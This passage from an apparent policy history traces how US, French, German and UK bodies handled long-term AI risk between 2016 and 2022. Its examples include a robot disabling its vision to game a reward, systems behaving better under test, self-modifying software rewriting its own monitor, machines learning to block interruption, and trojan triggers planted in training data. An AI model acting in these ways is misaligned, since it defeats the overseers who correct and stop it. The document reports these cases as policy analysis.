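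2. The best way to build the capacity to handle extreme future risks is to work on the milder ones that already exist, such as risks to security, privacy and safety, while also funding research on longer-term capabilities.
3. If the right policies for the two cases ever diverge, officials will notice in time to change course.

The council's conclusion depends on a premise it did not state, that people would notice in time when two different goals began to require different policies. Until then, the same policies could serve both goals.

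The argument works well for much of what the government was doing in 2016. Rules on testing drones over crowds should be the same whatever happens in 2050. Some work on ordinary machines would plainly help with extraordinary ones too. The council quoted a list of problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that Dario Amodei and five colleagues had released that year, which uses a housecleaning robot as its example:

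- The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- It earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- It has to treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, but it cannot keep asking people about every object.
- It experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- It learned to clean on a factory floor, and some of its habits are dangerous in an office.

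A robot that disables its own vision so that it won't detect dirt has the same kind of fault as a superintelligence that follows its instructions in a way nobody wanted, so fixing the robot may teach engineers something useful about the superintelligence.

However, work on present risks is not always good practice for dealing with later ones. A law against selling medical records protects patients, but it doesn't help researchers learn how to stop a machine that works around its off switch. Testing also has limits. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told one of the White House workshops that the most effective way to reduce unintended outcomes was extensive testing, in which developers list the bad things that could happen and create a test for each. Such tests might have caught the error in a photo-captioning program, mentioned in the report, that labelled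 some dark-skinned faces as gorillas. Testing works less well if nobody can think of the bad outcome beforehand, or if a system can recognise a test and behave better during it.

The council also wanted AI safety to become a mature branch of engineering, like the design of aircraft and bridges. Engineers in those fields learned a good deal from crashes and collapses, but Beckstead and Ord had already pointed out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe in this way.

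### Where the policies diverge

The claim that the two policies are nearly identical was already doubtful in 2016, because the council also recommended faster progress in AI. The federal government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the council saw "a strong case" for spending more. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said his biggest worry about AI was that "we do not have enough" of it. If the fears are unfounded, faster progress is mostly good news. If they are justified, a government would first want to know that research on controlling AI was keeping pace with research on making it more capable. The council could have replied with Vinge's 1993 argument that a country that holds back only lets another get there first. That argument concerns which policy to choose if the fears are justified, but does not show that the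 choice makes no difference.

In 2016 academics and commercial laboratories did most of the basic research and regularly published it. The council recognised that competition might make the laboratories more secretive and progress harder to monitor. It recommended that companies keep the government informed about their progress, including the likelihood of "milestones being reached soon", but did not suggest requiring them to. An official who took the danger seriously might also have wanted a legal right to this information while companies still had little reason to withhold it.

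The date when work has to begin may matter most, because waiting for a warning is safe only if the warning leaves enough time to do the work. Researchers told the council that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If reliable methods of control take 15 years and general AI arrives in 2040, the date from the survey, the work has to start by 2025. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, a companion document from the same month, noted that deep learning had needed more than 30 years of research. If methods of control take that long, the work should have started by 2010.

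The council did not propose delaying all research, so this calculation is a stronger objection to the scale and urgency of its plans than to their direction. Despite this verdict, MIRI called the report "very promising" and singled out the recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

### What would give warning

At the workshops, officials asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was approaching. The answers fell into three groups.

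| How general AI might develop | Example of a milestone |
|---|---|
| Narrow systems gradually take on broader and less structured tasks | A robot does all routine housecleaning as well as a person |
| Researchers unify separate methods | One method handles a range of applications that used to need several |
| Researchers solve particular problems, such as transfer learning (using knowledge from one task to learn another) | A system that can translate English into Spanish uses this knowledge to learn Chinese-to-French translation, or Russian poetry, much more quickly |

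Although the council deferred action, it recommended that its subcommittee monitor these milestones, revise the list as expert opinion changed, and report regularly to senior officials. It also wanted the government to watch other countries' progress. President Obama also spoke of watching for benchmarks in an interview that autumn.

But the council did not explain what anyone should do when a milestone was reached. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* shows the effect of this gap. It describes "foundation models" such as GPT-4, which developers train on large amounts of unlabelled data and can then adapt to fields as different as law, healthcare and science. Such models come very close to the 2016 milestones on unified methods and transfer learning. The passage calls for research on fabricated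 answers, bias, privacy and attacks, and for "appropriate safeguards", but does not mention the milestones or reconsider the policy that depended on them.

The housecleaning robot also turned out to be a poor warning sign. Systems that could write, translate and program were already in general use in 2023, when the council still thought engineers needed to make robots more capable, reliable and safe.

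### Research on machines that rewrite themselves

The companion plan of 2016 received less press coverage than the main report, according to CRA (2016), an American computing research association. A separate task force on AI drafted it, and its readers were mainly the agencies that fund science. The task force was a little more candid than the main report about the timing of general AI, writing that there was "no general consensus", though most researchers thought it was decades away.

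The last part of the plan's safety chapter, "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", begins with the possibility that AI systems could eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. The plan gives this process, which leads to the dystopia in the main report, as a reason for four kinds of research.

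Imagine a program that runs a region's electricity grid and can rewrite its own code. Its operators want cheap, reliable power.

- *Self-monitoring architectures* would check that the program's behaviour still fits its designers' original goals. If a new version cut costs by leaving a village without power, the monitor should notice. The difficulty is that a program able to rewrite itself might also rewrite the monitor.
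- *Confinement strategies* would keep the program from being released during evaluation. Engineers might connect it to a simulated grid and let it control the real one only after it had passed their tests. Vinge had doubted that confinement would hold a machine much cleverer than its guards.
- *Value learning* would let the program infer what people want. It might observe that operators always restore power to hospitals first, even though nobody had written this down. But people sometimes act from habit or by mistake, and the program would have to distinguish those actions from the ones that reflect their values.
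- *Value frameworks* that are "provably resistant to self-modification" would come with a mathematical proof that the program's values survive every rewrite. However often it improved its methods, it would still put the hospitals first.

The request for provable stability is the most ambitious, and it could conflict with the others. A proof applies only to the values engineers have written down. If they wrote "minimise cost" and forgot the village, the proof would guarantee that the system kept that mistake. The engineers would also need to ensure that a system that kept its values when it rewrote itself still let people correct them. The section contains no request for research on systems that accept shutdown, although Bostrom's institute had proposed this topic in the consultation.

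The task force had clearly read the literature on catastrophic AI risk, since it cited Russell, Dewey and Tegmark as well as a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy of responses to "catastrophic AGI risk." But the survey's title is in a footnote, and the section itself mentions no harm, so a reader could take it as advice on software maintenance.

This report classifies a request for work on a risk as acceptance, even if the request does not judge the risk itself. The council therefore deferred the risk in its main report and accepted it, in technical language, in the research plan published the same month. The two positions are compatible because the main report had called for long-term research, and the plan specified some of that research. The plan did not assign the four topics to any agency or give them a budget or a deadline.

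### The section in 2019 and 2023

The National Science and Technology Council updated the plan in 2019, under President Trump (*The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan*), and again in May 2023, under President Biden.

| Element | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment" | Same | None; three sentences under "Building Safe AI" |
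| Starting point | Software may eventually improve itself | Same | General AI may develop "through self-modifying AI or other means" |
| Harm named | None | None | "Existential risk" |
| Self-monitoring against original goals | Requested | Same | Gone; general monitoring of AI systems remains |
| Confinement during evaluation | Requested | Same, and a new preface mentions "containment" | Gone |
| Value learning | Requested | Same | Gone; a passage on security mentions metrics for "goal alignment" |
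| Values that provably survive self-modification | Requested | Same | Gone; formal verification of AI in general remains |
| Arrival of general AI | "Decades away", according to most researchers | Same | No date in the passage on general-purpose AI |

The section on value alignment is word-for-word identical in the 2016 and 2019 editions. Its survival through a change of president and party is only weak evidence that the new administration cared about it, because the 2019 edition reprinted most of the old text and added a new preface to each strategy.

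The new preface on safety focuses on attacks, such as corrupting the data an AI system learns from or extracting private information from it. It states that it had become clearer how people could make a system misbehave, learn false lessons or give away information. One paragraph also calls for methods of evaluation and containment that "scale to match the capability and complexity of AI". That is a stricter standard than Japan's 2017 guidelines, which made no extra demands of more powerful systems.

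In the 2023 edition, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that "long-term risks remain", including the existential risk associated with developing artificial general intelligence. It also listed large-scale harm that is hard to predict once AI is part of everything people do, and "specification gaming", in which a system meets its numerical targets but avoids the intended task. It concluded that all of these risks are difficult to quantify and "need additional research".

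This adopted government document clearly accepts the existential risk, stating it as a fact, whereas UN News had attributed it to worried outsiders in 2018. The document also does not repeat the 2016 advice that such concerns should have little impact.

The guidance for researchers, however, became much vaguer. In 2016, a funding official could have turned "value learning" into a call for proposals, but "additional research" on existential risk would leave that official to work out what to fund. Listing specification gaming as a long-term risk is also odd. The robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt is an example, and in 2016 the council had discussed the same fault as a practical problem in making cleaning robots safe.

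It is unclear who proposed the sentence on existential risk. The White House science office had asked for comments on the plan in February 2022 and received more than 60 replies, most of which mentioned ethics or safety. In one, GCRI (2022), a think tank that studies global catastrophic risk, quoted the 2016 plan's remark that designing "value alignment into systems remains an open research area" and agreed that the area was important. By May 2023 ChatGPT had also made general-purpose AI familiar to the public, so the drafters had several possible reasons for the change.

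### Whether money followed

The *2016–2019 Progress Report* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, describes the strategic plan as "guiding" federal research investments. If the plan did guide them, there should be new programmes that match the four requests made in 2016.

In 2019, the National Science and Technology Council listed the agencies' new work on safety and security. No item on the list concerns self-modifying systems or value learning. IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, had announced two programmes in December 2018, Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS) and Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI). DARPA, the military's research agency, followed in February 2019 with Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). All three aimed to protect AI from attackers. A "trojan" is a hidden trigger. An attacker might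 tamper with a car's training data so that the car mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever the stop sign has a yellow sticker on it.

The rest of the list consists of federal guidance on automated vehicles and a Defense Department commitment to lead in "military ethics and AI safety".

Such a list contains highlights, not every grant. A university researcher could have studied value learning with ordinary support from the National Science Foundation, which funded basic research across the field. The general spending figures do not settle the question either, because the $1.1 billion for 2015 covers all kinds of AI research. The evidence therefore shows no dedicated programme by 2019 but cannot rule out smaller sums.

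The council had recommended working on present risks to prepare for later ones, which partly justifies these priorities. A tool that finds triggers planted by an enemy might also help to find unwanted goals that emerge by accident. DARPA was also funding research on explaining AI decisions, which could help in the same way. But an accidental goal may be harder to recognise than a trigger that an enemy chose for a purpose.

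### Runaway AI in an intelligence forecast

In 2021 the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* mentioned "runaway AI". The council, a group of senior analysts within the US intelligence system, writes this long-range forecast for each new administration.

The analysts defined general AI as a future system that "may match or exceed a human being's understanding and learning capacity". They did not predict when it would arrive. On a chart of AI's progress from 1970 to 2060, they noted that the emergence and capability of general AI "are unclear". Five years earlier, the White House report had stated confidently that it was decades away.

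The section on AI discusses unemployment, privacy, biased decisions and the danger that military AI might escalate a conflict. Loss of control comes up later in the technology chapter, in a paragraph on existential threats, which the analysts described as threats that could damage life on a global scale. Their examples are runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. Their definition is much looser than Bostrom's, since a bad pandemic could meet it without endangering humanity's future.

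Vu (2021), a former US naval science official, summarised the advice in a commentary for a Singapore research institute, writing that such events are very unlikely and hard to forecast, but that identifying them and planning for them could make society more resilient. The analysts did not explain how an AI might run away or suggest what a plan for it would contain.

The forecast carries a notice, reproduced in Value Match's *CIA Global Trends A More Contested World 2040*, that it represents neither the "official, coordinated view of the US Intelligence Community nor US policy", so it is best read as advice from government analysts. They came close to accepting the risk, since they recommended preparation, but they gave it only two words in a list of unlikely disasters, so deferral is the better description.

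### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Those two words had some influence in Congress. LegiScan's *US SB4488* (2022) records that Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022, and that one more senator from each party joined as a sponsor. The version on Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation, would have created a committee of senior officials from across the government, including the heads of NASA, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. It would also have required the president to send Congress a detailed assessment of "global catastrophic and existential risk" within a year.

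*Senate Report 117-254*, in which the Senate committee explained the bill's purpose, named AI as a potential emerging risk and cited *Global Trends* for the point that technology both creates and reduces existential risk. But the committee described the danger as AI "being abused", which implies misuse by a person, whereas the intelligence analysts had written about runaway AI.

The bill never passed on its own. Its supporters proposed the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment appears in the Congressional Record (2022) for 11 October, and a revised version became law in December as part of that year's defence act.

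The Act does not name AI. Its list of threats includes severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden changes to the climate, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies. The word "accidental" could cover loss of control, unlike the Senate committee's phrase about abuse. The Act required officials to assess catastrophic risk by a deadline, but let them decide whether to examine AI.

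## Strong AI and the singularity in French and German inquiries, 2017–2020

In March 2017, a month after the European Parliament adopted its recital on AI that surpasses people, two French legislators discussed the singularity at length and argued against it. Claude de Ganay, a deputy, and Dominique Gillot, a senator, were the rapporteurs on AI for the parliamentary office for scientific and technological assessment, in which members of both chambers study technical subjects for their colleagues. They wrote *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017; official English summary, *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*) to calm a public debate that they considered alarmist. The office approved the report unanimously, which gives it the authority of a committee report, but it did not commit the government.

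### The argument against the singularity

The rapporteurs wrote in their summary that an imminent superintelligence was not a risk in the short or medium term and "relève du fantasme" ("belongs to fantasy"). They added that the reality of the long-term threat "n'est pas certaine" ("is not certain"). In the main text, they wrote that denying that strong AI is possible "n'a pas de sens" ("makes no sense"), but in a proposal on public education, they wanted people to be told that its arrival "reste peu probable" ("remains unlikely").

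The rapporteurs traced the public alarm to the open letter of January 2015, which they called a "lettre d'avertissement" ("warning letter"). They found it striking that "aucun argument sérieux" ("no serious argument") supported its warning. This criticism fits the publicity about the letter better than the letter itself, which only asked for research. The research priorities attached to the letter did give arguments, but the rapporteurs did not discuss them when they made the criticism.

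De Ganay and Gillot defined the singularity as the passage from weak AI to strong AI. (Weak AI is the usual French and German term for narrow AI.) Good and Vinge placed the dramatic change later, when machines that already match people start to improve themselves. The rapporteurs quoted Good's famous passage in a footnote but omitted the part most important for safety, his closing condition that the machine be docile.

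They also named Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who had testified to the US Congress in 2003, as the main person spreading the idea of this existential risk. This was odd, because a few pages later they called him the chief prophet of transhumanism, a movement that hopes technology will overcome suffering and even death. Kurzweil's dates for the singularity are easy to criticize, but Bostrom's argument about control does not depend on them.

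The rapporteurs took most of their case against strong AI from experts they had heard or read. Raja Chatila, who directed a robotics institute in Paris, said that a machine as intelligent as a person would first need to perceive itself and make sense of its surroundings. The sociologist Dominique Cardon thought believers in strong AI were projecting human ways of reasoning onto machines. Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist, objected to the claim that AlphaGo had beaten a man at Go, since a hundred engineers were behind the program. Yann LeCun had written that many disaster scenarios came from people unaware of the field's current limits.

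The rapporteurs were also interested in the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room". Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules. Questions in Chinese arrive, the person follows the rules to put together answers, and a Chinese speaker outside believes the person inside understands the language. Searle concluded that a computer running a program could likewise simulate understanding without having any.

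This may be right about minds, but it does not show that such a machine would be safe. If the messages leaving the room were instructions to a power station, the turbines would respond the same way whether or not the person inside understood them. Chatila's point about self-perception has a similar weakness, unless a machine needs self-perception to act effectively in the world.

De Ganay and Gillot gave better evidence when they compared AlphaGo with a human beginner at Go, who can speak and tell a cat from a dog. The program could do neither, which in 2017 was a good reason to think general AI was not close. The comparison is weaker evidence about the following decades, and the rapporteurs themselves noted that AlphaGo's victory had contradicted people who thought such a win impossible.

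They concluded that the future lay in "intelligence augmentée" ("augmented intelligence"), in which machines extend human abilities. In chess, they said, a team of one person and one computer still beats any computer alone. But the team keeps this advantage only while the person can contribute something the computer lacks.

They were sceptical despite hearing from people who were worried about AI. They met Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong, and quoted Armstrong's warning that strong AI might arrive "plus tôt que prévu" ("sooner than expected"). They also heard Cédric Sauviat, president of a French anti-AI association that wanted a worldwide legal ban on AI research, and found his case well constructed but excessive, even unfounded.

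### The red button

In a separate chapter on security, the rapporteurs took loss of control much more seriously. They described a study by three French researchers of how AI might cause a military crisis. In the scenario, the crisis results from a series of human choices and automatic responses, each harmless by itself. The machines don't intend harm or understand what they are doing, and their abilities already existed or were in development.

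De Ganay and Gillot also mentioned research that Google had publicised in 2016 on machines that might learn to prevent people from interrupting them. Armstrong co-wrote it with one other researcher. It concerns the off-switch problem in a machine that learns from experience. For example, a warehouse robot that earns a point for every box it moves may learn behaviour that keeps the operator away from the switch. The rapporteurs called for more work on this engineering problem, although it was close to what they had rejected as prophecy.

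In the second of their fifteen proposals, the rapporteurs asked for physical or virtual emergency stops, or "boutons rouges" ("red buttons"). They saw that these would not always help, because shutting down software that runs a city's electricity supply may cause as much damage as the fault itself. Chatila told them that by the time anyone reaches for the button, "c'est déjà trop tard" ("it is already too late"), and that people should monitor a system constantly to catch problems early. The rapporteurs also wanted AI systems to keep logs, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could trace the decisions behind a failure. They admitted that nobody could be sure of making algorithms safe, transparent and fair.

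In their first proposal, however, they warned against strict legal limits on AI research, and they refused to use the precautionary principle to restrict it in advance. They preferred an international or European charter, along with a national institute to lead public debate on ethics. The red buttons were therefore a recommendation for good practice, and no ministry was responsible for making sure they worked.

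When the office met to approve the report, its president, Jean-Yves Le Déaut, said that every intelligent machine should remain under human control. Gillot replied that this was the red button, which the report already covered. Le Déaut suggested repeating the point in the conclusion, and she agreed. The printed conclusion mentions neither the button nor his principle, but it repeats the claim that an imminent superintelligence is pure fantasy.

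### Later French reports

The data protection authority, CNIL, published its own report, *How can humans keep the upper hand?* (2017), nine months later. The report came out of a public debate on algorithms that people already met in everyday life, although its title could suggest superintelligence. With such algorithms, a person might lose the upper hand when a bank turns down a loan and nobody can explain the program's decision. This loss of control is limited to one decision, which a court or a manager can usually reverse.

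Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, attended the launch. According to the record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, Prime Minister Édouard Philippe had asked him to lead a mission on AI. Villani's team of seven drew on the two earlier reports and published its own in March 2018 to advise the government, which wanted a national strategy.

The official summary, *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018), begins with an economic policy built on data. According to the summary, France and Europe needed their own model because creating a "Google européen" ("European Google") would not necessarily win them a place in world AI. In its chapter on ethics, Villani's mission treated existential threats as speculation and moved on quickly to everyday algorithms. De Ganay and Gillot had given reasons for their doubts a year earlier, but Villani's team did not think the subject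 needed a rebuttal.

### How Germany defined strong AI out of its strategy

The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) deals with strong AI in a definition. Three ministries wrote the strategy and the cabinet adopted it on 15 November, so it has more authority than any of the French reports. It divides AI researchers into those who work on "strong" AI, meaning systems that have "the same intellectual capabilities as humans, or even exceed them", and those who work on "weak" AI, who use mathematics and computer science to solve specific problems. Röser (2021), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, gives the German terms as "starke KI" and "schwache KI".

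The government then based its strategy on the weak kind and listed five fields:

- deduction, such as software that proves a computer chip has no design errors
- systems that store and apply expert knowledge
- pattern recognition, including machine learning
- robots that control themselves
- interaction between people and machines through speech, images or gestures

This made funding decisions easier, because a laboratory could see whether its work fitted the list and the ministries did not have to settle an argument about the future of intelligence. They gave no reason for leaving out strong AI and did not call it impossible, remote or dangerous. Like the European Parliament's recital, the definition mentions machines that surpass people but describes no risk from them, so it does not dismiss, defer or accept one.

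The definition has a practical weakness because it sorts AI partly by what researchers are trying to build, and a team that sets out to solve a specific problem can end up with a system that does much more. Language models, for example, come from pattern recognition, the third field on the list. Their developers train them for the specific task of predicting the next piece of a text, yet the resulting systems are general-purpose. A government that funds only "weak" methods may therefore still help to produce strong AI. The definition also describes weak systems as "capable of self-optimisation", so the strategy may cover machines that improve themselves.

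The ministries set a higher standard in their foreword, writing that society needed future opportunities and risks to be "anticipated as far as is possible". They planned an AI observatory that could have done some of this work, and by 2020 it was developing indicators of how AI affected work and society. The government was also tracking the number of scientific publications, how many companies used AI, how universities taught it and what the public thought of it. Those figures are useful to an economics ministry, but none of them would show whether machines were getting closer to human abilities.

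The experts whom ministers consulted may have influenced the government's choice of definition. In its outline of July 2018, the federal government credited a forum on autonomous systems and a hearing to which Chancellor Angela Merkel had invited experts that May (Bundesregierung, 2018). The Bundestag, the federal parliament, had also created a study commission on AI, which began work a few weeks before the cabinet adopted the strategy. The ministries called this "important pioneering work" and expected recommendations from it. But the commission delivered its final report only in October 2020, nearly two years after the government had made its choice.

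The government updated the strategy that December. In its introduction, the Bundesregierung (2020) credited seven expert forums on subjects from research to health care, and a footnote referred readers to the strategy's website for a definition of AI. The OECD summarised the new priorities as the pandemic, the environment and international cooperation. After the spring and summer of 2020, the pandemic understandably seemed more urgent to ministers than strong AI. The coalition had also raised planned spending on AI up to 2025 from €3 billion to €5 billion.

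### Three reasons for leaving the subject alone

French and German officials had similar reasons for setting strong AI aside, though the French explained theirs much more fully. One reason was that strong AI was too remote or vague to guide policy. A health ministry can test a diagnostic program on 10,000 X-rays, count its mistakes and decide whether hospitals should use it. In 2018, nobody could run a comparable test on strong AI because it did not exist, and experts disagreed about what it would require. The ministry would almost certainly learn something from funding the X-ray test, but research on strong AI might yield nothing it could use.

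Another reason was that dramatic fears distract people from present harms. De Ganay and Gillot wrote of "écrans de fumée" ("smokescreens") that prevent people from asking the relevant questions. They were writing about transhumanism, but in the same passage they contrasted fears from films such as *Terminator* with real problems. Their own inquiry shows that attention is limited. They had little more than six months and left out military and medical uses of AI to save time, yet they devoted about six pages to the singularity and about one to the section on biased data, which can already keep someone from getting a job or a loan.

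The rapporteurs added that people might mistake real problems for science fiction and ignore them. For example, people might dismiss an engineer's report that a delivery robot sometimes resists its stop command. This is a better reason to describe such problems precisely, as the rapporteurs did in their chapter on security, than to avoid the subject.

The third reason was public trust. When the French government launched its AI initiative in January 2017, it cited polls in which 65% of French people were worried about AI's development, compared with 36% of the British and 22% of Americans. Myths do harm if they cause people to refuse a safe medical tool. De Ganay and Gillot therefore wanted educational television programmes, a trade fair and more balanced teaching in journalism schools. The German government likewise counted helping to make the debate on AI's opportunities and risks more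 factual ("zu versachlichen") as a success of its strategy.

But the polls do not fit the rapporteurs' view that films and alarmist journalism were to blame for much of the fear. The films they named, *Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Transcendence*, are all wholly or largely American, yet Americans were the least worried of the three groups. In another French poll, from January 2017, 64% of respondents saw algorithms as more of a threat than an opportunity because of the personal data that companies and others were collecting. People can worry about data collection without believing a myth about AI. Reassuring the public is also risky, because officials who have said that strong AI is unlikely will have less credibility if it arrives.

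### How much preparation a distant risk deserves

These arguments gave officials good reasons to spend most of their time on present problems, but do not establish that they should have done no work on strong AI. How much work was warranted depends on how likely the danger is, how bad it would be, and whether early work would reduce it.

A hypothetical fault in medical software with a 90% chance of injuring 10,000 people would cause 9,000 expected injuries, while a danger with a 1% chance of injuring 10 million would cause 100,000. The second danger is ninety times less likely but deserves at least as much attention, provided that someone can do something useful about it. Calling a danger unlikely is therefore only part of an answer. So is saying that it is not certain to happen, since the same is true of nearly every disaster that governments prepare for.

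This reasoning can be abused. Nobody had measured the chance of an AI catastrophe, and if the imagined disaster is large enough, any invented probability can look important. A finance minister would be right to refuse an open-ended budget for that reason. The case is much better for small projects whose results experts can check, such as research on machines that let people interrupt them. The German Federal Government planned at least 100 new professorships in AI. If one had gone to a specialist in the control of advanced systems, the rest could still have worked on medicine, manufacturing and biased data.

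De Ganay and Gillot offered the "millennium bug" as a lesson against panic, describing the fear of it as unfounded. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so from 1 January 2000 they might have treated the year as 1900. Very little went wrong, but programmers had spent years finding and correcting the faulty dates, so the outcome does not prove that the fear was unfounded.

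## The United Kingdom, from committee inquiries to non-aligned AGI, 2016–2022

On 12 October 2016, the day the White House published its report, British MPs published one on robotics and AI. They had heard evidence about machines that match or surpass people, but their recommendations did not mention such machines. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee contrasted superintelligence with the "real" risks of AI. Ministers took a different view in September 2021, when they told Parliament about the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence".

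### The Commons inquiry

*Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), a report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, says the committee began its inquiry because the Government could not supply a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee received 67 written submissions, questioned 12 witnesses and visited Google DeepMind in London.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records the first hearing, on 24 May. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened with Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon". Nick Jennings, from the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, replied that general AI was "an extremely long way away". Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, later apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question", which was whether AI could get out of control as it does in the film, even in the medium term,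 and if not, why not.

The witnesses mostly discussed when such a machine might arrive. Jennings said nobody in the room would be troubled by one in their lifetime. Rob Buckingham, who directed a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, said that too much science fiction would distract people from jobs and growth. Only Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, gave a reason why humans would stay in control. He said that if people regulated the technology properly, "those scenarios are headed off right away", but he did not explain which rules would achieve this.

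Another Labour MP, Jim Dowd, had already asked how anyone could be sure that a system that keeps learning will learn what its makers intended. Jennings said that engineers could prove some properties of fixed software, but that for adaptive systems this was science "we do not really know how to do in its general form". It was consistent to worry about the software and laugh at the film, because the learning systems of 2016 were weak. But the reassurance therefore depended almost entirely on general AI being far away.

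On the next panel, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute told MPs that in several surveys the average expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but thought their judgement still deserved weight.

Cotton-Barratt considered it premature to legislate for such machines, but he suggested that the MPs make the rules they were already writing robust to "quite radical improvements in capabilities". For example, a rule might require a doctor to check every decision by a diagnostic program. That works if the program makes twenty decisions a day but not if it makes a million, and a legislator who anticipated the second case would write a different rule.

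In April 2016, Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher and co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sent the MPs written evidence about superintelligence, titled *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In it he retold a half-joking calculation by I. J. Good. Someone had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the British economy at £100 billion. Good guessed that an ultra-intelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "mega-Keynes", or £100,000 trillion. But Good added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the machine might instead cause a loss of that size.

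Price thought a single decisive government intervention was impractical because its timing depended on discoveries nobody had made yet. He therefore recommended a standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser to monitor AI's long-term future and advise on it. He argued that the body had to be explicitly about the long term from the beginning, or short-term concerns would always push long-term ones aside.

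### What the MPs recommended

The MPs proposed a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. It would study what "recent and potential developments in AI" would mean for society, ethics and the law, and advise on any regulation needed "on limits to its progression". This wording is broad enough to include superintelligence, but the MPs' list of issues that needed monitoring consisted of verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety. It omitted the explicit long-term focus that Price considered essential.

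The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee noted a continuing debate about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible at all. It quoted, without endorsing or disputing, a warning from Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". The committee treated control more practically, citing evidence that engineers had no clear way to verify systems whose behaviour changes over time. It also mentioned work by DeepMind and Oxford on machines that do not learn to avoid interruption.

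This is a mild deferral. The MPs left the possibility open but did not address it separately in their recommendations. Five of the committee's ten members attended the 13 September meeting that approved the text; Stringer and Dowd did not. Tania Mathias, who chaired the meeting, said in a statement quoted in Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn* that AI had some way to go before it resembled *Star Wars*, but that "science fiction is slowly becoming science fact".

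The Alan Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the proposed commission nine days after the report came out, and the Government replied on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. Ministers set up an AI Council of outside experts, an Office for AI inside government, and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, rather than create the commission in the form the MPs had proposed.

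Between the two inquiries, parliamentarians continued to hear about the long-term danger in less formal settings. In July 2017 two all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs), which are informal associations of members with a shared interest, held a joint meeting on the question "How do we make AI safe for humans?" *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, from the APPG for Future Generations, lists Nick Bostrom and Edward Felten, a former deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House, among the speakers. Such a meeting has no authority to speak for Parliament.

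### The Lords and the "mundane" risks

The House of Lords appointed a 13-member committee on AI in June 2017. The committee took evidence from 57 witnesses at 22 sessions and received 223 written submissions, including one from Simon Beard and colleagues at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its members also visited Cambridge to meet researchers who studied the opportunities and risks of AI over the coming decades.

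*AI in the UK* (2018), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, defines general AI as a machine with all the intellectual capacities of a person, or a convincing simulation of them, which might go on to surpass people. The rest of the report uses "AI" to mean narrow AI unless otherwise stated, because there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI. It cites written evidence from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge for this. The German government made a similar choice later that year without giving a reason.

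That judgement was defensible in April 2018, but not for long. Within five years developers were releasing general-purpose models built with deep learning, the technique behind most of the narrow systems that the Lords described. The members had urged the country to invest in neglected kinds of AI as well as deep learning. Their caution may have been encouraged by the history of the field, in which, they recounted, waves of excitement had twice ended in disappointment. They also cited the Lighthill report, a British inquiry of 1973, which had doubted that anyone would achieve general-purpose AI in the twentieth century. That forecast was correct, but it was little evidence about what would happen later.

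In its summary, the committee wrote that it had discussed superintelligent machines, but that AI's real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". By using the word "real", the committee grouped superintelligence with the hopes and fears that were "out of kilter with reality". This comes closer to dismissing the risk than to deferring it, and the committee assigned nobody here to work on it.

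The contrast between mundane and remote risks is also of limited use, because a hospital that fights infections every day still needs a fire alarm. The Lords' argument would have been stronger if they had shown that work on the remote risk was useless in 2018, or that it took money or expertise from work on bias and privacy. They reported witnesses who believed that films and newspapers were drawing attention away from immediate problems and towards threats that were "still remote", such as superintelligence. Many of the researchers who complained about public fears also worried that hostility would hold back their field, as it had held back genetically modified crops. These researchers had an interest in calming the public, just as institutes for existential risk have an interest in their subject being seen as important, so the members had good reason to judge both sides by their arguments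 rather than their reputations.

The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a think-tank commentary published that week, quoted the sentence about mundane risks and objected to what the Lords had left out.

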